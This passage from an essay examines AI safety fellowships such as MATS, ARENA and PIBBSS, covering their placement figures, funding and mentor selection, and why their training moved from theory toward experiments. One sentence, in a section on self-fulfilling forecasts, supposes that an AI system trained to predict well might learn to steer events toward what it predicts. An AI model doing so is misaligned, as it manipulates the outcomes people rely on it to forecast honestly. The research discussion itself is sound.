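These rates are high for a program that doesn't guarantee anyone a job, but Anthropic looks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time role there. It also chooses the fellows, so some of them might have been hired without the fellowship. Some may also have been through MATS, which lists a study of AI agents that found and exploited flaws in blockchain contracts as a joint project with the Anthropic program. Both programs could therefore count the same person as a success.

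The program is the clearest case of an employer shaping what newcomers learn, because Anthropic picks the people, the questions and the mentors, then hires from among the fellows. It provides less evidence about independent programs such as MATS. Future hiring figures may be harder to interpret, because some fellows may be hired for work other than safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today* lists machine-learning performance and reinforcement learning among the tracks for January 2027.

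### ARENA and a count of public profiles

The London bootcamp ARENA surveyed all 26 people who finished its course in June 2026. Six (23 percent) had full-time jobs in AI safety due to start within four months, but ARENA reported that all six had secured them before the course began. The course had therefore had no effect on placement at that point.

Another six participants were in a hiring process, two of them because they were at ARENA. Eight more were applying for jobs, and five planned to apply. The remaining participant intended to work on the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity.

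Participants did think they had learned a lot. On a ten-point scale, they rated their skill in evaluating language models at 3.7 before the course and 7.3 after it, and in reinforcement learning at 3.0 and 6.0. They guessed that the five weeks of material would have taken them nearly ten weeks to learn on their own. When asked for the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 of the 26 mentioned machine-learning skills and 12 mentioned connections in the field.

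ARENA is often a step towards another program. In *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Chris Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA, Pivotal and PIBBSS. Seven people had gone directly between ARENA and MATS, and 13 between SPAR and MATS.

Clay estimated that about 80 percent of the alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. If that is right, frontier labs are not the main employers of fellows in general, though several of the nine programs prepare people for policy or journalism. Clay also estimated that about 30 alumni, or 4.5 percent, worked at frontier labs but outside their dedicated safety teams.

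The 80 percent figure is rough. Clay used AI tools and personal judgment to decide who worked in AI safety, and later said there was no formal definition. The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to list a safety fellowship on LinkedIn. Eleven percent of the group took another fellowship afterward, which would keep them in the field even if no employer had hired them.

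| Program | People covered | Response or coverage | What counts as a placement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Past cohorts; over 200 fellows since early 2025 | No rate given | Full-time safety work at Anthropic | Over 35% |
| ARENA, June 2026 | 26 who finished | 100% | Confirmed full-time safety job starting within four months | 6 people (23%), all with jobs arranged beforehand |
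| Nine fellowships, including 67 people from Pivotal | 647 public profiles | A third to a half of alumni | Working in AI safety, by Clay's judgment | About 80% |

The three results measure different things, so ranking the programs by them would be a mistake. An ARENA participant who joined METR six months after the course would count in Clay's figure but not in ARENA's. An Anthropic fellow who did the same would not count toward Anthropic's 35 percent.

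### Programs for theorists

PIBBSS, renamed Principles of Intelligence, is the best-documented program for people from theoretical subjects, though it also admits experimental scientists, lawyers and others. Its early cohorts did a lot of theory. In 2023 one fellow, Cecilia Wood, studied agents that can change their own goals. Another, Martín Soto, looked for an algorithm that would let an agent commit to a policy before learning certain facts, including mathematical ones. His algorithm had many of the properties he wanted but lacked some important ones.

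None of PIBBSS's reviews gives a placement rate. After the first fellowship, in 2022, PIBBSS judged that the program had made a significant difference to 12 of its 20 fellows. Some had changed careers or taken jobs, but PIBBSS did not count them. In *Retrospective*, Nora and Dusan (2024) reported that some of the 18 fellows from 2023 had joined safety organizations such as Apart, while others had entered further programs such as Astra, taught university courses on AI safety or stayed on as PIBBSS affiliates. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on the 2024 fellowship describes individual successes, but PIBBSS offers the full report only to funders.

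Principles of Intelligence counts 73 alumni "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities" on its homepage, which is the nearest thing to a total. Its fellowship had 20 people in 2022, 18 in 2023 and 12 in 2024, and now takes about 20 a year. If 2025 was a typical year, the organization had about 70 alumni from the fellowship by the end of it, plus some from a longer program for established researchers, so 73 placements would be almost everyone.

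Some of these placements may not be new jobs in AI safety, which would make the record less remarkable. Most fellows already have a PhD or are working on one, and some hold permanent university posts. A philosopher who spent a summer at PIBBSS and returned to the same department could count as placed in a university. It isn't clear from the homepage whether such people are included.

Iliad, which teaches mathematics for AI alignment, is closer to a pure theory program. Its four-week Intensive resembles ARENA, but Iliad tells applicants to expect more math and less coding. Subjects include learning theory, agent foundations and debate. Staff noticed that students still liked having some coding in the day. Iliad selected applicants for its later programs in 2026 by their estimated mathematical strength.

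Web searches in late 2026 found no figures on what Iliad's alumni did next. The first Intensive wasn't held until April 2026, and a student who took the month-long course and then a three-month fellowship would have been busy well into the summer, so any outcomes published now would mostly show who had found a job quickly.

### Theory jobs outside the labs

Theorists who leave these programs have a few places to apply. The Alignment Research Center has very few posts, and the UK AI Security Institute mostly offers grants. Principles of Intelligence offers several posts of its own, and in early 2026 it advertised two-year positions jointly with the Fields Institute, a mathematics research center in Toronto.

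| Post | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS Fellowship | 3 months | $4,000 a month, plus help with housing |
| Research residency in applied mathematics, with Iliad | 6 weeks | $6,000 to $15,000 in total |
| Affiliate of Principles of Intelligence | 6 to 12 months | $6,000 to $10,000 a month |
| Fields Institute postdoc | 2 years | 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year |

All four are temporary. The postdoc is the most like an ordinary job, but its top salary is about a quarter of the lowest Anthropic offers alignment researchers, and less after currency conversion. A theorist could therefore turn down an available theory job because a lab pays several times as much.

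The Fields posts are also for a particular kind of theory, the mathematical foundations of interpretability, according to Principles of Intelligence's *PrincInt (PIBBSS) opportunities*. Topics include mean field theory, which simplifies a very large network by describing the average behavior of its parts, and data attribution, which traces a model's behavior back to the training examples that produced it. A specialist in agent foundations would have to change subject to apply, but would still work in mathematics.

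Principles of Intelligence also wanted experimenters when it recruited research staff for its own interpretability project. It advertised for a research engineer and a research scientist on short contracts, and for more of each as permanent staff.

### Eight careers

The people below trained in a theoretical or conceptual setting, or came to AI safety through PIBBSS, and their later work is publicly documented.

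| Person | Program | Latest known position | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Herrmann | PIBBSS, 2022 | Assistant professor of philosophy, University of North Carolina | Stayed in theory |
| Yevgeny Liokumovich | PIBBSS, 2024 | Assistant professor of mathematics, University of Toronto | Stayed in theory |
| Agustín Martinez Suñé | PIBBSS, 2024 | Postdoctoral researcher, University of Oxford | Mostly theory, applied to language models |
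| Johannes Treutlein | MATS, 2022 | Anthropic | Moved to experiments |
| Thomas Larsen | MATS, 2022–23 | AI Futures Project | Moved to policy, then forecasting |
| Eleni Angelou | PIBBSS, 2023 | Fellow at GovAI, a governance research center, in winter 2026 | Moved to policy |
| Jesse Hoogland | MATS, 2022–23 | Executive director of Timaeus | Runs an organization combining theory and experiments |
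| Adam Shai | PIBBSS affiliate | Founder of Simplex | Started an organization combining theory and experiments |

Treutlein's early work was theoretical. MATS notes that after the paper he wrote with Evan Hubinger at MIRI, he published another on how to reward forecasters for honesty when a forecast can change the outcome.

A bank run is a simple example of the problem. Suppose a forecaster's announcement affects whether customers panic, so that announcing a 10 percent chance of a run makes the chance 10 percent, and announcing 50 percent makes it 50 percent. The forecaster pays a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. For a forecast *p* that makes itself true, the expected penalty is:

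*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

That comes to 0.09 for the 10 percent forecast and 0.25 for the 50 percent one. Both forecasts are accurate, but the forecaster does better by choosing the one that makes the world more predictable. An AI system trained to predict well might learn to influence events for the same reason. Studying this requires definitions and proofs, whereas Treutlein's stress-testing work at Anthropic relies on experiments.

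Larsen left technical research altogether. After studying with John Wentworth and Nate Soares at MATS, he continued the work at MIRI before leaving to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization. He now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, and helps decide grants at the Long-Term Future Fund.

In a testimonial for MATS, Larsen says that without the program he would have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning when none of your hypotheses is exactly right, "because I liked math". MATS gave him his own view of which parts of the alignment problem mattered most. This is one of the few first-hand accounts of a theorist's priorities changing, and his changed under two mentors who did conceptual work. But he went on to do conceptual work at MIRI, so this change does not explain why he later turned to policy.

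Theorists can keep doing theory by starting or running an organization, as Hoogland and Shai did. Hoogland joined Hubinger's stream at MATS and became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He helped organize conferences on the subject, which led to a research agenda called developmental interpretability. Timaeus now pursues that agenda, drawing on a mathematical theory of learning.

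Shai was an experimental neuroscientist at Stanford who became interested in computational mechanics, a theory of what a system must keep track of to predict its surroundings. While at PIBBSS, Shai and colleagues found signs that transformers represent this information in the geometric pattern the theory predicts. Shai founded Simplex to continue the work. PIBBSS reported that Shai was about to take on fellows at MATS. Shai's career would be hard to classify in a count of theorists who stayed or left.

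All three people who stayed in theory did so at universities. Liokumovich already had his post, but the fellowship changed his subject. Martinez Suñé got a new position, with an offer that PIBBSS credits directly to the fellowship. These cases fit the scarcity of theory jobs at safety organizations, but eight people are too few to estimate how often theorists leave theory. Most of the eight also appear on their program's homepage or in its reports because things went well, so theorists who looked for work without success and left the field would not be listed.

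### Too few jobs or a change of mind

A move like Treutlein's has at least two plausible explanations. A theorist may want to keep doing theory but find that the only permanent jobs are for experimenters. Or the theorist may decide that experiments on real models are more useful, and would have moved even with a theory job on offer. Both lead to a job running experiments at a lab, so we can't tell them apart from a list of current employers.

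Why theorists moved matters for the demand explanation. If nobody would pay them to do theory, a program that cared about its alumni had a practical reason to train more experimenters. If they instead changed their minds about the research, the program's staff and mentors may have changed theirs for the same reasons, without any influence from employers.

Some supporters of theory think it needs experiments. In an appeal for donations, PIBBSS distinguished its approach from the purely theoretical work of MIRI and the Alignment Research Center because it thought experiments on current models could help produce new concepts. It thought a lack of machine-learning engineering experience often held theorists back, so it paired them with engineers. clem_acs, a forum user who had led the fellowship, defended speculative research on agency and minds but thought it benefited "a huge amount" from close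 contact with empirical work.

That is a belief about research, and PIBBSS had expressed a version of it before the appeal. In its review of the 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS regretted that fellows had known too little machine learning to connect their ideas to current AI systems. Still, an organization asking for $3 million has some reason to emphasize what donors like, and a person can find an argument more persuasive when it also leads to a job.

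Job application records would be the most direct evidence of why theorists joined labs. A theorist who joined one after being rejected by the Alignment Research Center and several postdocs probably did so because of the shortage of theory jobs, while one who never applied for a theory job, or turned one down, probably had another reason. Someone who turned down a postdoc may have wanted a lab salary without having changed their mind about research.

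The dates of people's writings could help too. If a researcher argued publicly for experiments a year before looking for work, the job probably didn't prompt the argument. Larsen's testimonial is less useful here because he wrote it after the program, when he already knew the outcome.

Professors are another useful comparison because they can usually change topic without changing employer. If mathematicians and philosophers with secure posts turned to experiments as often as theorists who needed a job, a shortage of theory jobs would be unlikely to be the main cause of the shift. In 2024, PIBBSS projects moved closer to current machine-learning systems, and the fellows were more senior on average than the year before. This is slight evidence that theorists changed their minds about which work to do, but PIBBSS chose both the fellows and the mentors, and few of the fellows were professors.

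Funding new theory jobs would better test why theorists moved to experiments. If a funder offered ten five-year theory posts at lab salaries, former theorists now running experiments could apply without losing pay or security. If many applied, that would suggest they had left theory for lack of good jobs. If hardly any did, most had probably changed their minds about theory, or had been away from it too long to feel able to return.

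Application numbers for existing programs are only weak evidence of what training people wanted. Iliad took 16 of 40 applicants for its April 2026 course, while 571 people applied to ARENA for a course that began with 27. Far more people evidently wanted training in experiments, but Iliad's course was new and little known, and many applicants may have chosen ARENA because they had seen which jobs were open.

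## Other explanations for the turn to empirical work

MATS turned to experiments in 2022 and 2023. At the time, it depended on a few donors, had hardly any spare mentors, and had a co-director who thought experimental research was usually better. Any of these could have changed the training even if no lab had been hiring.

### Donors' preferences

In a 2023 reply, Kidd wrote that MATS's choice of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders". Kidd largely agreed with those preferences, but wanted more donors so that MATS could support more speculative research. Kidd was acknowledging fairly directly that different donors would have meant a different mix of mentors. The reply did not mention employers.

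Donors had this influence because they looked at the list of mentors before deciding how much to give. After the Winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS said that its funding limited how many fellows it could admit, and that this funding depended partly on "funders' enthusiasm for the mentors". An organizer choosing between two equally good mentors therefore had a reason to pick the one donors would like more.

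Kidd told Haimes that from the start he had tried to understand and copy how Open Philanthropy made its funding decisions. MATS assembled a committee of the experts whom Open Philanthropy consulted, or would have consulted, and used their advice to choose mentors. Open Philanthropy liked the system and gave more money. Haimes thought this sounded like a red flag, or at least an orange one. Kidd denied that MATS chose mentors entirely to suit its funding, but agreed that in the early days MATS had talked more with grant managers about which research they wanted to support.

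Kidd said in the interview that the donor had by then trusted MATS to choose for at least two and a half years. The interview took place about 18 months after MATS published its 2024 study of employers, so the closer discussions probably ended around the spring of 2023 and would have covered much of the period when MATS was turning to experiments.

Fellows also had to satisfy donors themselves, because they needed outside money for the extension. MATS designed the research plan that fellows write midway through the program around the Long-Term Future Fund's application form. In Winter 2023–24, 42 fellows applied to the fund and 30 received grants. The MATS alumni who graded the plans awarded up to 20 points for describing the risk, 40 for explaining how the research would reduce it, and 40 for planned activities and outputs. Theorists could write such a plan, but those who expected to spend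 months looking for the right definition would have had fewer outputs to list than experimenters.

However, donors may have preferred experiments for the same reasons as everyone else, including a belief that safety teams needed experimenters. They also took some of their ideas from MATS. The funders whom yams and colleagues interviewed in 2024 wanted more proposals in a few established directions, such as the agendas of MATS mentors. An established direction also need not be experimental, since agent foundations, a theoretical field, is older than most safety research on language models. Open Philanthropy paid for the theory pilot in 2021.

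Donors also differed in what they wanted to fund. Kidd told Haimes that some, such as Longview Philanthropy, were more selective about research than Open Philanthropy. He said they looked for work that Open Philanthropy had missed and had trouble finding any. Donors like these might have favored neglected theoretical work over another interpretability stream.

### Who offered to mentor

Kidd also wrote in 2023 that MATS had put out a broad call for mentors and turned down only about two of the people who were interested. It had 15 mentors that summer, so it accepted nearly everyone who volunteered. This suggests that the mix of research depended more on who volunteered than on a decision to favor experiments.

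The theorists who mentored at MATS in 2022 were there partly by chance. Kidd told Haimes that he had mostly picked the first full-scale cohort's mentors because their writing had influenced him or because they spent time at the Berkeley offices where he worked. He later thought this was an arbitrary way to steer a field, and when MATS received funding for 60 fellows, he looked for expert advice. Consulting more widely would tend to move the program towards what the field as a whole was doing. If most of the field was running experiments by 2023, MATS could have turned to experiments without any pressure from employers.

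The experts had their own specialties, though. For Winter 2024–25, MATS had 12 advisors, most of whom worked in several areas. Six worked on AI control or red-teaming and six on interpretability, but only one on agent foundations. MATS generally accepted prospective mentors whom the advisors rated 7 out of 10 or higher. Among those rated between 5 and 7, it chose mentors who would make the research more diverse, partly to correct for the advisors' possible biases. The advisors included Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, so some of the expert advice came from employers.

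By then MATS had far more volunteers than places, and it published the research areas of 86 of the 87.

| Track | Applied | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| All | 86 | 38 | 44% |

The AI agency track was the closest to theory. It included agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and the study of how AI could learn human values. MATS accepted six of the track's applicants, and would have accepted between six and seven at the overall rate. The acceptance rate was lowest in interpretability, an experimental field with large teams at the labs. So MATS did not remove theorists once it could choose its mentors.

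Some theorists may not have applied to mentor because they thought MATS preferred experiments. The six it accepted also had slightly fewer fellows each, with 10 among them, compared with 77 among all 38 mentors in the program. Still, a lack of mentors explains the research mix in 2023 much better than the mix since. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people applied to mentor a later summer cohort, and MATS rejected most of them.

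A program can do little when suitable mentors are unavailable, as MATS found when it looked for governance mentors. Kidd wrote that MATS approached seven governance and strategy researchers in Summer 2023 and only one was interested. It tried again that winter with little success. Before the next two cohorts, it contacted 25 and heard from seven who might take part. Kidd thought other fellowships had already recruited many of the people available. Some researchers may also have wanted to avoid MATS's associations with AI alignment and the Berkeley community around it.

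A similar record for theorists would show whether they declined to mentor or MATS never asked them. Some potential mentors became unavailable for reasons that had little to do with the labs. MIRI, for example, was moving from agent foundations into technical governance by 2024. Kidd said he would have been excited to see Vivek Hebbar, Thomas Kwa and three others continue their agent foundations research there. Hebbar had been a MATS mentor in 2022 and 2023.

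### The case for experiments

One reader of MATS's review of its Summer 2023 cohort worried about "Goodhart-ing", or pursuing an easy measure of success instead of success itself. The reader thought MATS might be passing over more speculative and neglected research in favor of projects with quick feedback and results that outsiders can easily recognize as progress.

Kidd disagreed. He thought projects that frequently "touch reality" often did the most to reduce the risk of catastrophe. He described MATS as mainly a program for prosaic alignment, which focuses on AI systems like today's. It supported more speculative work for its "exploration value", in case the main approaches failed. He also pointed out that the cohort had included work on agent foundations and several new or neglected agendas.

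Evaluations and mechanistic interpretability made up a little over half of the projects. When another reader asked what share would be reasonable, the critic suggested half as much or less, especially for evaluations. Both sides accepted a mixed program but disagreed about how much of it should depend on quick feedback.

Supporters of empirical work argue that researchers can believe a mistaken theory for years without feedback, while an experiment can reveal the mistake within a week. Critics worry that some important questions can't be tested quickly, perhaps because they concern AI systems that nobody has built yet. A program that rewards fast results will tend to neglect those questions even if its staff think they matter.

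Kidd defended experiments for their value to safety and did not mention jobs. Program leaders have an obvious reason to explain their choices this way, but Kidd also admitted in the same reply that donors influenced those choices, which is about as unflattering as admitting that employers did. That admission makes Kidd's stated belief more believable, and suggests that MATS would have favored experiments to some extent regardless of the job market.

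Legible results also help fellows who need jobs. At the end of the Winter 2023–24 program, over 60 percent of fellows said their publication record was an obstacle to a safety career, making it the most commonly named obstacle. That share had fallen during the program, but had risen during the previous one. MATS thought the new cohort had focused more on publishable projects instead of repeatedly changing direction.

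One mentor later complained that most projects at a MATS poster session looked shallow. The mentor argued that even when mentors want fellows to think carefully, the fellows' careers benefit most from work that others can easily evaluate. During a 2017 internship, the mentor had spent three months thinking about AI safety and produced only some blog posts, but thought the time was useful. The mentor therefore began choosing fellows who would be happy to sit and think. An applicant with no technical background replied that mentors who would allow this were very hard to find.

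If the mentor is right, employers can encourage quick experiments without asking for them. Employers need some evidence of what a candidate can do, so fellows choose projects that will provide it in time. This pressure is probably weaker than fellows fear, because employers told MATS they relied more on people they trusted than on publications.

### What applicants wanted

In 2024 Kidd published the research interests of 1,331 MATS applicants and 54 prospective mentors. Interpretability was the most popular area in both groups. This is good evidence that many newcomers wanted to do empirical research without MATS having to persuade them.

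But applicants' wishes had limited influence over which experiments MATS taught. The program was already planning to reduce interpretability's share of fellows' research, and the following winter it turned away most of the interpretability researchers who offered to mentor.

It is harder to tell whether applicants caused the earlier move away from theory. In 2024, yams and colleagues still saw many aspiring Connectors among applicants, but most Summer 2026 applicants to MATS chose the Empirical track. By then, MATS was known mainly for experiments, which would have attracted experimenters and discouraged some theorists. Applicants' preferences from early 2022, before MATS had that reputation, would be much better evidence.

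In Winter 2023–24, MATS also asked fellows which organizations they wanted to see at a career fair. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were the top three. Only 23 of the 63 fellows answered, and mentors had already selected all of them, so the answers are weak evidence of what applicants in general wanted. The results were similar to the previous summer's, apart from interest in the new government institutes.

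### Jobs and research interests

The career-fair results led to a long discussion under MATS's review of the cohort. Akash, a forum user who worked in AI policy, doubted that most fellows could do the most good at the three labs, and thought government institutes, METR or new organizations seemed better.

Kidd replied that the fellows' research explained their choice. Most worked on subjects such as interpretability and oversight, in which the labs had some of the world's leading teams. Only 8 percent worked on agent foundations and 3 percent on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification. Kidd also saw a growing belief that most useful alignment research would happen at the labs or at outside organizations with special access to their models.

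Akash suspected "bidirectional causality", meaning that some people want to work at labs because they like the research, and others take up the research because they want to work at labs. Akash also pointed out that MATS chose both the mentors and the fellows, so it could not treat the fellows' interests as independent of its own choices.

Neel Nanda, who acknowledged that working at Google DeepMind biased him, defended the fellows' preference for the labs as long as they meant the labs' safety teams. He argued that whichever company builds AGI needs an excellent alignment team, and that some research requires direct access to frontier models. He added that early-career researchers would find more skilled colleagues there and learn more engineering. He thought the alternatives suited fewer fellows because the government institutes and METR mostly did evaluations, Redwood did not seem to be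 hiring, and inexperienced researchers who started organizations would probably fail.

Nanda's argument assumes that fellows want to continue with the same research, which he said was often but not always true. It explains why someone already trained in interpretability would apply to Anthropic, but not why so many fellows were learning interpretability, which was Akash's question.

Kidd accepted that money and status might attract some fellows, but thought most were sincere. Mentors had rated how strongly each fellow was motivated to reduce the risks from AI, and 85 percent of fellows received at least 6 out of 10. Another commenter was not reassured, because many of the mentors had chosen to work at labs or closely with them.

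Kidd then reported that 63 percent of fellows with ratings of 5 or lower had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27 percent of the others. Lab mentors might have been stricter judges, or might have had more fellows with weaker motivation. Kidd thought both were probably true, while the commenter thought the second was much more likely. There were too few low-rated fellows to settle the question. If the ratings covered the same 56 fellows as the mentors' other assessments, only about eight fellows had low ratings, and about five of those had lab mentors.

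The commenter also thought MATS's applicant pool already leaned towards people who would work at labs, because donors had favored the kind of research labs do. If so, donors influenced applicants before MATS selected anyone, and a survey of what applicants wanted would partly measure what donors wanted.

### The order of events

Most of the turn to experiments came before MATS first interviewed employers in early 2024, so any influence employers had on it must have been informal.

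The job market was very small when the turn began, which makes strong demand from employers a less likely cause of the early change. Kidd told Haimes that many people came to the San Francisco Bay Area in the summer of 2022 to work on AI safety and very few got jobs, as if they had arrived two years too soon. Scarce jobs could have made MATS train people more carefully for the few that existed, but in late 2022 it still named MIRI and ARC among the places where alumni might work.

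After the interviews, MATS decided to favor Iterators. For Winter 2024–25, it assigned 59 of 77 fellows, or 77 percent, to oversight and control, evaluations, and interpretability. Another 10 fellows, or 13 percent, were in AI agency. In the last cohort before the decision, 79 percent of fellows were in the first three areas.

The decision to favor Iterators thus had no visible effect on the balance between theory and experiments. It may have changed whom MATS admitted within each area, since both Iterators and Connectors can work on interpretability. But if MATS's clearest response to employers barely changed the balance, vaguer signals from employers are less likely to have transformed it a year earlier.

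### ERA and other programs

Akash argued that MATS had a choice, because the ERA fellowship was giving most of its 2024 places to governance. ERA's example shows that a fellowship could recruit successfully without concentrating on the labs' research. But the two programs were partly competing for the same mentors. Kidd wrote that if ERA disappeared, MATS would do its best to support many of ERA's governance mentors, so ERA's focus on governance may have made it harder for MATS to do the same. ERA may also have had other employers in mind. And since ERA favored governance rather than theory, its example doesn't show that MATS could have found places, mentors and money for more theorists.

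Similar changes at other programs are weak evidence too, because the programs share people. Kidd told Haimes that MATS had no room for at least 100 good prospective mentors, and that for two or three years he had passed their names to as many suitable programs as he could find. He has also advised SPAR and Pivotal and helped fund PIBBSS. If these programs came to resemble MATS, the reason could be shared mentors and advice rather than a shared job market.

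### How the causes reinforce one another

Labs that hire experimenters also create future mentors. Suppose a program starts with 10 mentors who run experiments and 10 who do theory, and each trains two fellows per round. Thirty percent of the experimental fellows and 10 percent of the theorists find research jobs, and half of those who do return as mentors for the next round. If no mentor leaves, the experimental mentors increase by 30 percent each round and the theorists by 10 percent. After five rounds:

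Experimental mentors = 10 × 1.3⁵ ≈ 37

Theoretical mentors = 10 × 1.1⁵ ≈ 16

The share of experimenters has risen from 50 to 70 percent, although nobody running the program decided to favor them. Applicants who want to work with the available mentors would also turn to experimental work, and donors might see it as more established because it is the larger field.

This process is too slow to explain the turn to empirical work by 2023. At least two of the 16 new mentors at MATS in Winter 2023–24, Jessica Rumbelow and Jesse Hoogland, were former fellows, so most had come from elsewhere. The same process can also benefit theory on a small scale. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the few theorists who stayed on as a mentor, said that an earlier cohort had led to the hiring of a researcher for her agenda.

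Labs can change a program much faster by hiring its existing mentors. Evan Hubinger's move from MIRI to Anthropic, for example, changed what his fellows learned without any change in MATS's policy. If labs had hired people to prove theorems in 2022 and 2023, some of those people would probably have become MATS mentors, and the program might have kept more theoretical work without asking employers what they wanted.
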